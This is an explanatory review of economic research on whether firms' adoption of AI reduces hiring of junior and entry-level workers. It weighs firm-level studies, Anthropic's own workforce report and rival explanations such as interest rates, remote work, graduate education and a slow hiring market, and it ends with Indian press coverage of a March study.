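Surveys, payrolls and official records group people by occupation or industry, not by whether their employer uses AI, so they can't show that the firms hiring fewer beginners are the ones that adopted it. They also can't explain why a firm with AI would hire fewer beginners but keep its experienced staff. Economic theory suggests some reasons, and two research teams have looked for the effect in individual companies' records.

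### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach in a classroom, such as the rules of bookkeeping or the grammar of a programming language. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) defines tacit knowledge as practical skills that are hard to codify and that people acquire by interacting with others at work. For example, an accountant may sense that a client's figures need a second look without being able to say why.

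Language models learn mainly from text, so they should do best where people have already written their knowledge down. New graduates have plenty of this codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, while their senior colleagues have both. AI that supplies codified knowledge cheaply therefore competes mostly with graduates. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) rates tasks on this basis, from those that mostly need senior professionals to those that entry-level workers can do by following clear procedures.

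The idea fits the age pattern in the Stanford payroll study, where automated use of AI was associated with much slower employment growth among the youngest workers than among older ones. But models may also learn some of what experienced workers know if they are trained on emails, code reviews and customer service transcripts, which contain traces of that knowledge.

In Ide's model, novices acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside experts, and the best experts each teach several novices, which spreads good practice. Automating entry-level work raises output immediately, but it can reduce later growth if it moves novices away from the best experts. For example, a leading engineer who used to train five beginners might now train one, while the other four find jobs at weaker firms. Employment would be unchanged, so the loss would not appear in hiring statistics. The model also allows for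 technology to raise growth by letting the best experts teach more novices.

### Who pays for a beginner's training

Employers have long had reason to be wary of training people, as the economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A bank that teaches an analyst general skills may lose the analyst to a rival before it has recovered the cost. Firms cover the cost by giving juniors work that earns money while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's review of contracts. If AI can review the contracts, that work no longer pays for the associate's training.

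Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, turn this into a model of when training remains worthwhile. The answer depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

ratio = output of a fully trained worker / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above Euler's number *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the whole career path collapse. With invented figures for a law firm:

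| | Trained lawyer's output per hour | Output of a novice just better than AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | $300 | $60 | 5.0 |
| Stronger AI that helps only with junior work | $300 | $150 | 2.0 |
| Stronger AI that also helps trained lawyers | $450 | $150 | 3.0 |

The same improvement in AI puts training at risk in the middle row but not in the last row, where it also makes trained lawyers more productive. Rayo described this to Kellogg Insight (2026) as "a race between the two" effects, one reducing the profit from an apprentice and the other increasing it.

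The threshold depends on the model's assumptions, so a real firm could not apply it directly. The model assumes, for example, that apprentices cannot pay for their training in money, now or later, but real graduates can pay for part of it by accepting a lower salary. If many did so, starting pay should have fallen in exposed jobs, but the Stanford payroll study found no clear sign of a fall.

### How AI could help beginners

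Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, note that experiments consistently find the largest productivity gains from AI among less experienced and less skilled workers. If AI lets junior workers do work that used to require senior ones, employers might want more juniors rather than fewer.

Hosseini and Lichtinger, two Harvard economists, reconcile these experiments with falling junior employment by separating three effects of AI. It takes over some junior tasks completely (displacement). It speeds up the junior tasks that remain, so the same work needs fewer people (productivity). It also lets juniors take on some senior tasks (reallocation). When a firm needs its tasks done in combination, only reallocation increases the demand for juniors.

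At a hypothetical firm, juniors work 1,000 hours a month. AI takes over 200 hours of that work, leaving 800. It also makes juniors 25% more productive at the rest, which cuts the time needed to 640 hours. They take on 60 hours of work from senior colleagues, bringing the total to 700. The firm now needs 30% less junior time, even though each junior is more capable than before.

That assumes the firm sells no more than before. If AI makes its product cheaper and customers buy more, the firm will need more of every kind of worker. In this example, output would have to grow by about 43% to restore the original 1,000 hours. That much growth is plausible for a software start-up but not for a payroll department, whose workload depends on how many people the company employs. Hosseini and Lichtinger summarize an earlier study by Hampole and colleagues, which found that greater exposure to AI between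 2010 and 2023 reduced demand for labor in the affected work. It also found that more productive firms added jobs elsewhere and that total headcount changed little.

### Firms that recruited people to introduce AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The May 2026 version of their paper covers about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. Revelio assigns each position a seniority level, so "junior" refers to the job and not to the worker's age.

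They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator," someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. They searched the advertisements for keywords and had a language model check the matches. By March 2025, 10,433 firms qualified. These adopters were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the employment, because they tend to be large.

Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters relative to other firms, and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

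Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm. This is a triple difference, which adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. With invented figures:

| Change in employment | Junior | Senior | Junior minus senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | −4% | +8% | −12 points |
| Other firms | +2% | +5% | −3 points |

The triple difference is −9 points. A hiring freeze across a firm would lower both of its figures and so cancel out. The actual estimate was again a fall of roughly 9% after six quarters.

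The details fit the theory fairly well. At companies that adopted AI, junior employment in high-exposure occupations fell by about 7% relative to low-exposure ones between late 2022 and early 2025. These companies' advertisements for junior jobs also listed fewer AI-exposed tasks. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that senior tasks were moving into those advertisements, so the most hopeful of the three effects has been weak so far.

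Companies that adopted AI reduced junior employment mainly by hiring less. Separations of juniors fell too, and slightly more juniors were promoted. Swedish employers show a similar pattern, according to an article in ProMarket. Where exposure to AI was high, hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 fell sharply, and the change in separations was only about a quarter as large. Swedish employment protection makes dismissals difficult, which could explain the result there, but American employers can dismiss people much more freely and still adjusted mostly through hiring.

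The fall began in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. This is close to Tucker's date, and Hosseini and Lichtinger accept that it is surprisingly early for AI to have taken over much work. They suggest that managers acted on what they expected AI to do. A firm has reason to stop recruiting now if it thinks AI will soon handle its junior work and finds it costly to recruit people and then dismiss them. Hosseini and Lichtinger cannot test this directly with their data. If they are right, and firms have overestimated AI, junior hiring could recover.

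The 9% gap is between two sets of firms, so it doesn't mean that the economy lost 9% of its junior jobs. If adopters have about 16% of junior jobs and nothing changed at other firms, the loss would be around 1.4% of all junior jobs in the sample. It would be smaller if some of the juniors whom adopters turned away went to work for the other firms. But many employees use chatbots at firms that never advertised for an integrator. If this "silent" adoption reduced junior hiring there too, the comparison would understate the effect.

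### Firms that paid for AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, measured AI adoption by what firms spend. Two of them work for Ramp, which processes company card payments and bills, and the third for Revelio Labs. They linked Ramp's payment records to Revelio's workforce data for 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026.

Kharazian and colleagues counted a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. They ranked adopters by monthly AI spending per employee over those three months. The top third, the heavy spenders, averaged about $34 per employee and the rest about $3. They compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI but later did.

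Over the two years after adoption, entry-level employment at heavy spenders averaged 12% higher than expected from the comparison, and total employment averaged 10% higher. Entry-level workers became a slightly larger share of those firms' staff. Light spenders showed no significant change in entry-level employment, although the entry-level share of their staff fell by half a percentage point.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that using AI makes a firm stop hiring beginners, but it comes from very small companies. The 1,664 heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees, about ten of them entry-level, so a 12% increase is roughly one extra person per firm. The 3,969 light spenders averaged 100 entry-level employees each, so as a group they employed about 24 times as many entry-level workers as the heavy spenders. On these averages, a 0.5% fall at the light spenders would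 cancel the whole gain. The study could not have detected a fall that small, because the margin of error for that group is about 3.5 points.

"Entry-level" is also a broad category here. It covers 42% of the staff at a typical adopter, while workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford payroll sample. A firm could hire fewer new graduates even as its entry-level headcount rose.

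### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

The two studies use the same company's workforce records and reach opposite results:

| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of adoption | An advertisement for someone to introduce AI | Three months of AI spending |
| Adopters | 10,433 firms, larger than others on average | 5,633 firms, of which the heavy spenders average 27 staff |
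| Comparison | Firms without such an advertisement | Firms that adopted later |
| Junior or entry-level employment | Down about 9% after six quarters | Up 12% at heavy spenders, no clear change at light spenders |

Both could be right about their own firms. Large companies may be using AI to manage with fewer juniors while small technology companies use it to grow. But small firms cannot have made up for all the junior jobs lost at large ones, because Tucker's records cover firms of both sizes and still show a fall in young people's employment in the most exposed industries.

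The other possibility is that neither result is mainly an effect of AI. Firms choose whether to adopt it, and those that do already differed from other firms beforehand. In Kharazian and colleagues' data, venture capital had backed 34% of adopters but fewer than 10% of the firms that never adopted. The typical adopter had grown by 6% in the year before it started paying for AI, compared with 1.6% for a typical non-adopter. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would therefore mistake growth that was already under way for an effect of AI.

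Kharazian and colleagues use later adopters as the comparison for this reason, which removes much of the problem but not the problem of timing. Suppose a start-up raises $10 million in March, and in April it begins to recruit and buys everyone a coding assistant. A similar start-up raises its money a year later. The first will outgrow the second during that year whether or not the coding assistant helps.

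The size of the estimates suggests that something like this happened. By the 24th month, total employment at heavy spenders was 57% above the comparison group's, although few firms had been adopters for that long. Heavy spenders initially spent about $400 a year per employee on AI, and their average salary was around $126,000. So small a purchase seems unlikely to have caused so much growth. Their total employment also differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the 11 months tested before adoption, when chance alone would usually produce at most one such month. When Kharazian and colleagues looked at each sector separately, the growth was significant only in information, which includes software, internet and media firms.

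Hosseini and Lichtinger's result has the opposite weakness. A chief executive who wants to cut costs might end the graduate recruitment scheme and advertise for someone to automate the work in the same quarter. Junior employment would then fall after the advertisement even if the automation failed. Their triple difference removes shocks that affect a whole firm equally, and they also control for anything that affects all juniors in an industry, but neither step removes the effect of one firm's decision to cut its juniors.

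They did check for earlier trouble by measuring time from each adopter's first integrator advertisement. Adopters did not differ significantly from other firms in the two years before the advertisement. Their junior employment began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after two years. The absence of an earlier difference is evidence against a slow decline having led firms to adopt AI, but not against a sudden change of strategy like that chief executive's.

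### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic has used AI more intensively than almost any other employer, and in October 2026 it published an account of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Its four researchers include the two who wrote the March study. They report that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the report at length, juniors had fallen since early 2025 from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff.

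Anthropic had tripled in size in a year, so the smaller share of juniors doesn't mean it has fewer of them. Technical staff went from 61% to 56% of the workforce. For every 100 employees at the start, 61 were technical staff, about 13 of them junior. After tripling, there would be 300 employees, including 168 technical staff, about 24 of them junior. The number of juniors would have nearly doubled while their share of technical staff fell by a third.

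The change in the number of juniors hired is less clear. Their share of technical hires fell to a third of its earlier level, so total technical hiring would have had to triple to keep the number steady. Technical hiring grew, according to the report, but the published extracts do not give the rate.

Part of the evidence that AI caused the shift comes from managers. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. A larger share, more than half, were looking for different skills. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report, adds that the number of juniors grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. This comparison is more informative than the company-wide share because it holds the employer constant. But roles with complex uses of Claude may also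 be where a company growing this fast most needs people who can work without supervision.

Outside researchers questioned the report's purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarizes their comments to the Guardian. The newspaper noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as early as November. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the report was "written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares" and lacked an assessment by outside auditors. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to hand software development to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Ide has a similar worry about who will train the next experts.

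Posada's objection matters because a claim that Claude can do junior engineers' work is also an advertisement for Claude. But the report includes some less flattering material. Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code is not necessarily better code and that employees' adoption of AI tools "is not random." They also write that none of the measures Anthropic has taken to protect its staff "directly address the slowdown in junior hires."

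Even if every figure is right, the figures may not apply to other employers, because few resemble Anthropic. In an earlier study, Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers were in a privileged position, with early access to the newest tools. A bank or an insurer would adopt such tools later and would probably not be tripling its staff at the same time.

The Guardian also quoted an objection from Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University. Frank's paper, which is in peer review, finds that conditions in AI-exposed job markets were already getting worse before ChatGPT's release.

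## Tests of rival explanations

Frank objects that AI-exposed jobs were in trouble before ChatGPT, which points to causes other than AI. Economists have proposed higher interest rates, the end of a hiring boom, remote work, problems particular to graduates and a general shortage of openings. Any of these could explain part or all of the 14% fall in job starts in Anthropic's March study.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same method to test several rival explanations on the ADP payroll records. For about 600 occupations, they calculated how employment of workers aged 22 to 25 changed between November 2022 and June 2026. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, giving larger occupations more weight. Adding a control, such as each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, limits the comparison to occupations that are similar in that respect. If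 the gap shrinks, the control may explain part of it.

| Control added | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1* | −5.9* |
| All three | −8.0* | −5.1* |

*Change in young employment in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that are not significant at the 5% level.*

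The Stanford economists prefer the first column because those records also show what happened before the pandemic.

### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that higher interest rates caused the effect attributed to AI in the Stanford payroll study. Both are economists at Google, which sells generative AI and so has an interest in the answer. Their main evidence is 238 million American job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast between September 2019 and August 2025. Advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

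Employment would have followed with a delay, as firms stopped replacing people who left. AI, by contrast, would have to have affected employment very quickly, because nearly half of the decline that the Stanford economists found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had let other companies build ChatGPT's technology into their own software only that March, and it did not release a version with security assurances for large companies until August. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of firms with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services.

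Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. This could distort the payroll result, which counts people in jobs, but not the March study's result, which counts people starting jobs.

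If AI were replacing beginners, advertisements for junior jobs should have fallen faster than those for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in the most exposed occupations, the two fell roughly in parallel and junior advertisements stabilized sooner. Researchers at the New York Fed later reached similar conclusions with a different exposure score. But advertisements do not always track hiring. In early 2020, advertisements fell more in exposed occupations than in others, while payroll records show that hiring fell less.

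Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied within weeks in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They used estimates by Gregor Zens and two co-authors of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that jobs more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. When they split occupations into those more and less sensitive to rates, young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both halves.

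Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited the same research by Zens for the opposite point, because it found that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. But that research dates from 2020, when "easily automated" did not mean "suited to a language model." Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these sectors among the most sensitive to the cost of capital.

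Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the payroll gap, which goes from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The Zens estimates of that sensitivity limit the strength of this evidence. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, the estimates come from rate changes before 2020 that acted mostly through goods-producing industries, so they may not measure how the 2022 rate increases affected banks, consultancies and software firms. The estimates also combine workers of all ages.

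The later period provides better evidence, because interest rates stabilized and then fell while the payroll gap kept widening through mid-2026. Rates may well have started the decline, but they don't explain well why it continued. Tucker's estimate that rates account for up to a quarter of the decline by mid-2025 seems reasonable.

The peak in advertisements adds to the doubts about the March study's 2022 baseline. But the study's two rates of job starts did not visibly separate until 2024, two years after that peak. An explanation based on interest rates has to account for that delay too.

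### Trends from before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used state records of unemployment benefit claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate "unemployment risk", the rough probability that a worker is claiming benefits. For each of 22 broad occupational groups, they divided the number of claimants by the number of people employed.

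The risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in AI-exposed occupations than in less exposed ones such as construction. This gap widened during the pandemic, when many office workers could work from home. It narrowed from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. Risk in exposed occupations therefore started to rise months before ChatGPT's release. It leveled off after the release, although an effect of AI should have grown as more firms adopted the technology.

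Frank and colleagues then allowed the link between exposure and risk to vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Exposed occupations had seemed to do much worse after ChatGPT's launch, but the extra effect after the launch was no longer significant with this adjustment. However, the rate was near zero in early 2022 and above 5% by mid-2023, so the months with high rates are almost the same as the months after ChatGPT's launch. This overlap makes the two effects hard to separate statistically.

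Unemployment risk was unusually low in early 2022 and later rose to about its pre-pandemic level, so much of the rise may have been a return to normal. Most new graduates also don't appear in data on benefit claims.

Frank and colleagues therefore also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They took the first jobs that graduates started a given number of months after finishing their degrees, and compared each graduating class's share of the most AI-exposed tenth of jobs with its share of all jobs:

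gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs

If the class of 2022 accounted for 10% of all first jobs started three months after graduation but 9% of the exposed ones, its gap, the percentage difference between those shares, would be −10%. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost identical paths on this measure. The classes of 2021 and 2022 fell below that path before ChatGPT's release and stayed below it, with little change at the release. They had no such shortfall in the least exposed tenth of jobs.

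The classes that were under-represented in exposed jobs were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, and that pattern was if anything clearer. This suggests that good graduate jobs in general had become harder to get, not just exposed ones. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates, which seemed to point to AI as a cause, but the difference disappeared when Frank and colleagues followed every class for the same length of time.

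The payroll records also show movement before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, starting in 2018:

- From its 2018–2019 level, relative employment rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020.
- It then fell by about 30 points up to June 2026.
- The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, undid the pandemic rise. The other 17 took relative employment below its old level.

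The decline continued for more than three years. If it were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped once relative employment returned to its old level. The continued decline is the Stanford economists' strongest answer to Frank and colleagues, because it shows that the payroll gap does not result from choosing an unusually good starting month.

But the first 13 points of the decline took almost two and a half years and the next 17 took a little over three and a half, so relative employment fell by about 5 points a year in both periods. That steady pace does not point to ChatGPT. A single cause may have been at work throughout, or a new cause may have taken over just as the old one faded, and these totals can't distinguish the two.

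Frank and colleagues suggest several causes that were already present in 2022: interest rates, remote work, overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic, and a change in tax law. From 2022, under Section 174 of the tax code, American companies had to deduct research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. This made developers more expensive just as hiring slowed. Frank and colleagues call the tax explanation a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the change's effect on jobs.

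Both of these causes should matter most in technology. When the Stanford economists left out technology firms, the payroll gap narrowed only from 19.3 to 16.6 points, so neither can explain most of it.

No divergence is visible before 2024, which counts in the March study's favor. But each month's sample has perhaps 80 relevant job starts, so a gentle decline could have begun earlier without being noticeable.

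### Remote work

Remote work is the rival explanation that fits the age pattern best. In Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, two economists based in Britain argue that it makes beginners less worth hiring, because they are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly. Their model calculates what a junior is worth to a firm:

value of a junior = (current surplus + *λ* × value of a senior) / (*r* + *λ* + *δ*)

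The current surplus is what the junior produces in a year, minus wages and the cost of seniors' time. *λ* is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, *r* is the interest rate and *δ* is the rate at which juniors leave.

Suppose a senior is worth 100, and *r* and *δ* add up to 0.3. In an office, the current surplus is 15 and *λ* is 0.2, so a junior is worth (15 + 20) / 0.5 = 70. If remote work cuts the surplus to 10 and *λ* to 0.1, the junior is worth (10 + 10) / 0.4 = 50. When juniors and seniors are equally hard to recruit, the junior share of hiring is the junior's value divided by the sum of the two values. Remote work therefore lowers the junior share from 41% to 33% in this example, without any effect from AI.

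Emanuel and colleagues provide evidence for the mechanism. In a study cited in a later version of Lambert and Schindler's paper, they found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18% more feedback. They also estimate that remote work can account for 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since 2019.

Remote work and AI also affect largely the same jobs. Across 683 occupations, Lambert and Schindler found a rank correlation of 0.77 between theoretical AI exposure (β) and the share of 2021 and 2022 job advertisements that offered remote work. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. A study that includes only one of the two factors can therefore attribute the other's effect to it.

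To separate them, Lambert and Schindler used online résumés covering 243 million new hires, along with 407 million job advertisements. The data come from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and run from 2017 to 2025. They first estimated how each kind of exposure was related to the junior share of new hires, then put both into the same calculation:

| Effect on the junior share of hires | On its own | With the other included |
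|---|---|---|
| AI exposure, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| AI exposure, by firm and occupation | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Remote work, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Remote work, by firm and occupation | −1.88 | −1.57 |

*Percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, comparing 2023–2025 with the years before the pandemic.*

The AI estimate shrinks by about 70% and the remote work estimate by only about 16%. In the job advertisement data, where the outcome is the share of advertisements asking for no more than three years' experience, the AI estimate changes sign.

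Lambert and Schindler also compared employers that had similar exposure to both AI and remote work but differed in whether they had actually adopted remote work. Those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted further away from juniors.

Lambert and Schindler's remote work score records what employers offered, but they had no equivalent data on which firms adopted AI. Their measure of AI exposure, β, is a judgment about what language models could do. This makes the comparison somewhat unequal, because when two causes overlap this much, an analysis tends to attribute the effects of both to the better-measured one. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that β would need an implausibly large amount of random error to produce their result. The simulations are less informative about errors that are not random. Lambert and Schindler also stress that their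 results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and do not rule out strong effects of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation on ADP's records, with the same remote work scores, and got the opposite result. By 2025, one standard deviation more AI exposure lowered the junior share of hires by 1.06 points compared with 2019, or by 1.52 points with remote work included. The estimate for remote work went from slightly negative to slightly positive.

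The results may conflict partly because the studies define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler used a seniority label based on job titles and work history, while the Stanford economists used age. A 24-year-old whose title is "associate" is junior by age but not by that label. The samples also differ. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés from four countries, and the Stanford economists used American payrolls.

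In the payroll version, with exposure to both AI and remote work included, the AI estimate was already −0.59 in 2018 relative to 2019, almost as large as the −0.64 for 2022. Exposed occupations evidently varied from year to year before either AI or remote work was widespread, so only the larger declines after 2022 stand out.

Looking at jobs that people can't do from home avoids some of these problems. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but usually have to be on site. Among on-site occupations in the payroll data, employment of young workers also grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, so remote work cannot be the whole explanation. Earlier research also suggests that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, so the two explanations are not fully separate.

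Remote work should also mainly hurt beginners, so it could explain the gap even though job starts did not fall among workers over 25. Timing is a slightly more useful test, since remote work spread in 2020 and 2021 and would have needed about three years to produce a gap that appeared in 2024. Lambert and Schindler expect some delay, though, as emergency arrangements became permanent.

### Education

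The control for education weakens the payroll result the most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the share of each occupation's workers who have a college degree, the estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank from −0.18 to −0.09. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it was −0.08 and no longer significant. The margin of error on that last estimate is about 0.11, so it is consistent with both no effect and the original −0.18.

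Education could be a separate cause. Students who missed months of normal teaching during the pandemic may have left college with weaker skills, which would make employers more reluctant to hire them into graduate jobs. The number of graduates competing for those jobs has also grown. Both changes would reduce hiring in occupations that score high on AI exposure, even if AI had no effect.

But the control may also remove part of the effect of AI. Colleges teach mostly codified knowledge, which is what language models handle best, so an occupation's share of graduates is partly another measure of its exposure. If AI reduced young employment by 18% in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge and nothing else changed, the exposure measure β and the college share would each approximately identify those jobs, and the calculation would split the decline between them. The estimate for β might be halved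 even though AI had caused the entire decline.

The Stanford economists found this kind of overlap when they scored occupations directly on codified knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with higher scores, but the link was no longer significant once they controlled for the share of college-educated workers.

The data also contain no unexposed equivalent of an accountant or a financial analyst, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range. The true figure is nearer 18 points if the college share mostly reflects exposure to AI, and nearer 9 if it mostly reflects separate problems in the graduate job market.

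Splitting the occupations by education gives each side some support. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, and extends there to workers up to age 30. Poorer college teaching can hardly explain the gap in those occupations. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall and exposure to AI made much less difference. This fits the view of Frank and colleagues that the whole market for new graduates has weakened.

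If education also accounted for half of the 14% fall estimated in the March study, the remaining fall would be about 7%. The survey is too small to distinguish a 7% fall from no fall.

### A market with few hires and few layoffs

William Rodgers and Alice Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026). Since April 2023, job openings and hiring have fallen while layoffs have stayed low. People who already have jobs are fairly safe, but new entrants suffer first because they need a vacancy. Among new graduates entering the labor market, the share with a job fell by 3.2 percentage points, while the equivalent share among people aged 25 to 64 hardly changed.

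Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, similarly said in Ember's *Young Graduates Face the Grimmest Job Market in Years* (2026) that hiring had slowed generally and that people who needed a first job were probably the worst affected. Luke Pardue of the Aspen Institute added a more gradual cause: older workers are staying in their jobs longer, so fewer people move up and fewer entry-level positions open. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates of young adults have lagged behind those of other workers at every level of education. A general slowdown would produce this pattern.

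Rodgers and Kassens tried to measure how much each cause contributed. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), they related people's employment in the Current Population Survey to five conditions in their state, including job openings and the number of advertisements asking for AI skills. For recent graduates between April 2023 and December 2025, the results were:

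| | Share with a job | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | −2.6 | +2.2 |
| More advertisements for AI skills | −0.8 | +1.7 |
| Shrinking manufacturing | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| The other two factors | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Actual change** | **−3.2** | **+2.0** |

*Percentage points.*

Fewer job openings are the largest factor in both columns, and Rodgers and Kassens conclude that the business cycle is still the main cause. But AI matters more in their results than that conclusion suggests. Among all 18- to 24-year-olds, rising demand for AI skills accounts for about 45% of the fall in the share with a job and a third of the rise in unemployment.

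These percentages could overstate or understate AI's role. An advertisement for someone with machine-learning skills shows that employers want different abilities, but it doesn't show that AI has taken over a beginner's tasks. And if a firm stops advertising junior jobs because it uses AI, the calculation attributes the missing advertisements to fewer openings rather than to AI. The model also fits poorly in places. It treats the decline of manufacturing as a reason for more graduates to have jobs, which is odd, and its five factors together predict a fall of only about 1 percentage point in the share with a job, a third of the actual fall.

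The March study's comparison is stronger evidence against this explanation than against any of the others, because job starts did not fall among young people in unexposed occupations or among workers over 25. That leaves the possibility of a freeze confined to entry-level office jobs. Ember reports that the slowdown has been concentrated in technology, media, accounting and consulting, which traditionally attract young graduates.

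### What the March study's comparison can rule out

Because few people in the unexposed group work at a desk, the March study's comparison removes only what affected cooks and financial analysts alike.

It can largely rule out:

- a fall in young people's hiring across the whole economy
- a slowdown in office hiring that affected workers of all ages equally
- the shrinking of a narrow age group as its members grow older, because the study counts job starts

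It cannot rule out:

- interest rates that hit banks and software firms harder than restaurants
- a return to normal after unusually heavy recruitment of young office workers in 2022
- remote work, which is rarely possible in the unexposed occupations
- weaker demand for new graduates in general
- a decline in office hiring that began before ChatGPT but was too small to see in the survey

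## India: recruitment figures and the debate about new engineering graduates

Indian news outlets reported the March study within a day, and commentators soon applied it to India's new engineering graduates. The study's figures on hiring, unemployment and tasks are all American, and only its records of Claude use cover other countries. The 14% fall in job starts is therefore not an estimate for India, where the biggest technology employers recruit very differently and depend on customers abroad.

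### Indian coverage of the March study

The Press Trust of India, a news agency, published a story on 6 March 2026 that ran as Rediff's *Anthropic Study* (2026) and, under a milder headline, as Telangana Today's *AI impact on jobs still limited but younger hiring slows* (2026). The story quotes the phrase "suggestive evidence," omits the 14% and does not mention India or engineering graduates. It says that the hiring of younger workers had slowed but not in which country, and only a reference to US employment projections hints that the workers were American.

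Gaurav (2026), in *The first AI casualty may be entry-level hiring*, noted that the study used US survey data. Padmanabhan (2026) led with a different result, in *AI job exposure highest among older, highly paid and educated workers*. That headline is accurate about exposure, but Massenkoff and McCrory detected slower hiring only among the young.

Two firms that coach candidates for India's civil-service exams were less careful. Vision IAS's *The jobs that AI could most certainly replace* (2026) says that higher exposure goes with "increasing unemployment," although the study found no systematic increase. Vajiram and Ravi's *Impact of AI on Jobs and Employment, Insights from the Anthropic Study* (2026) acknowledges that the data are mainly American, but then uses the 14% in a section about India as an example of falling demand for beginners. It also states as a finding that companies hire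 fewer juniors because AI can do their tasks, although Massenkoff and McCrory did not establish the cause.

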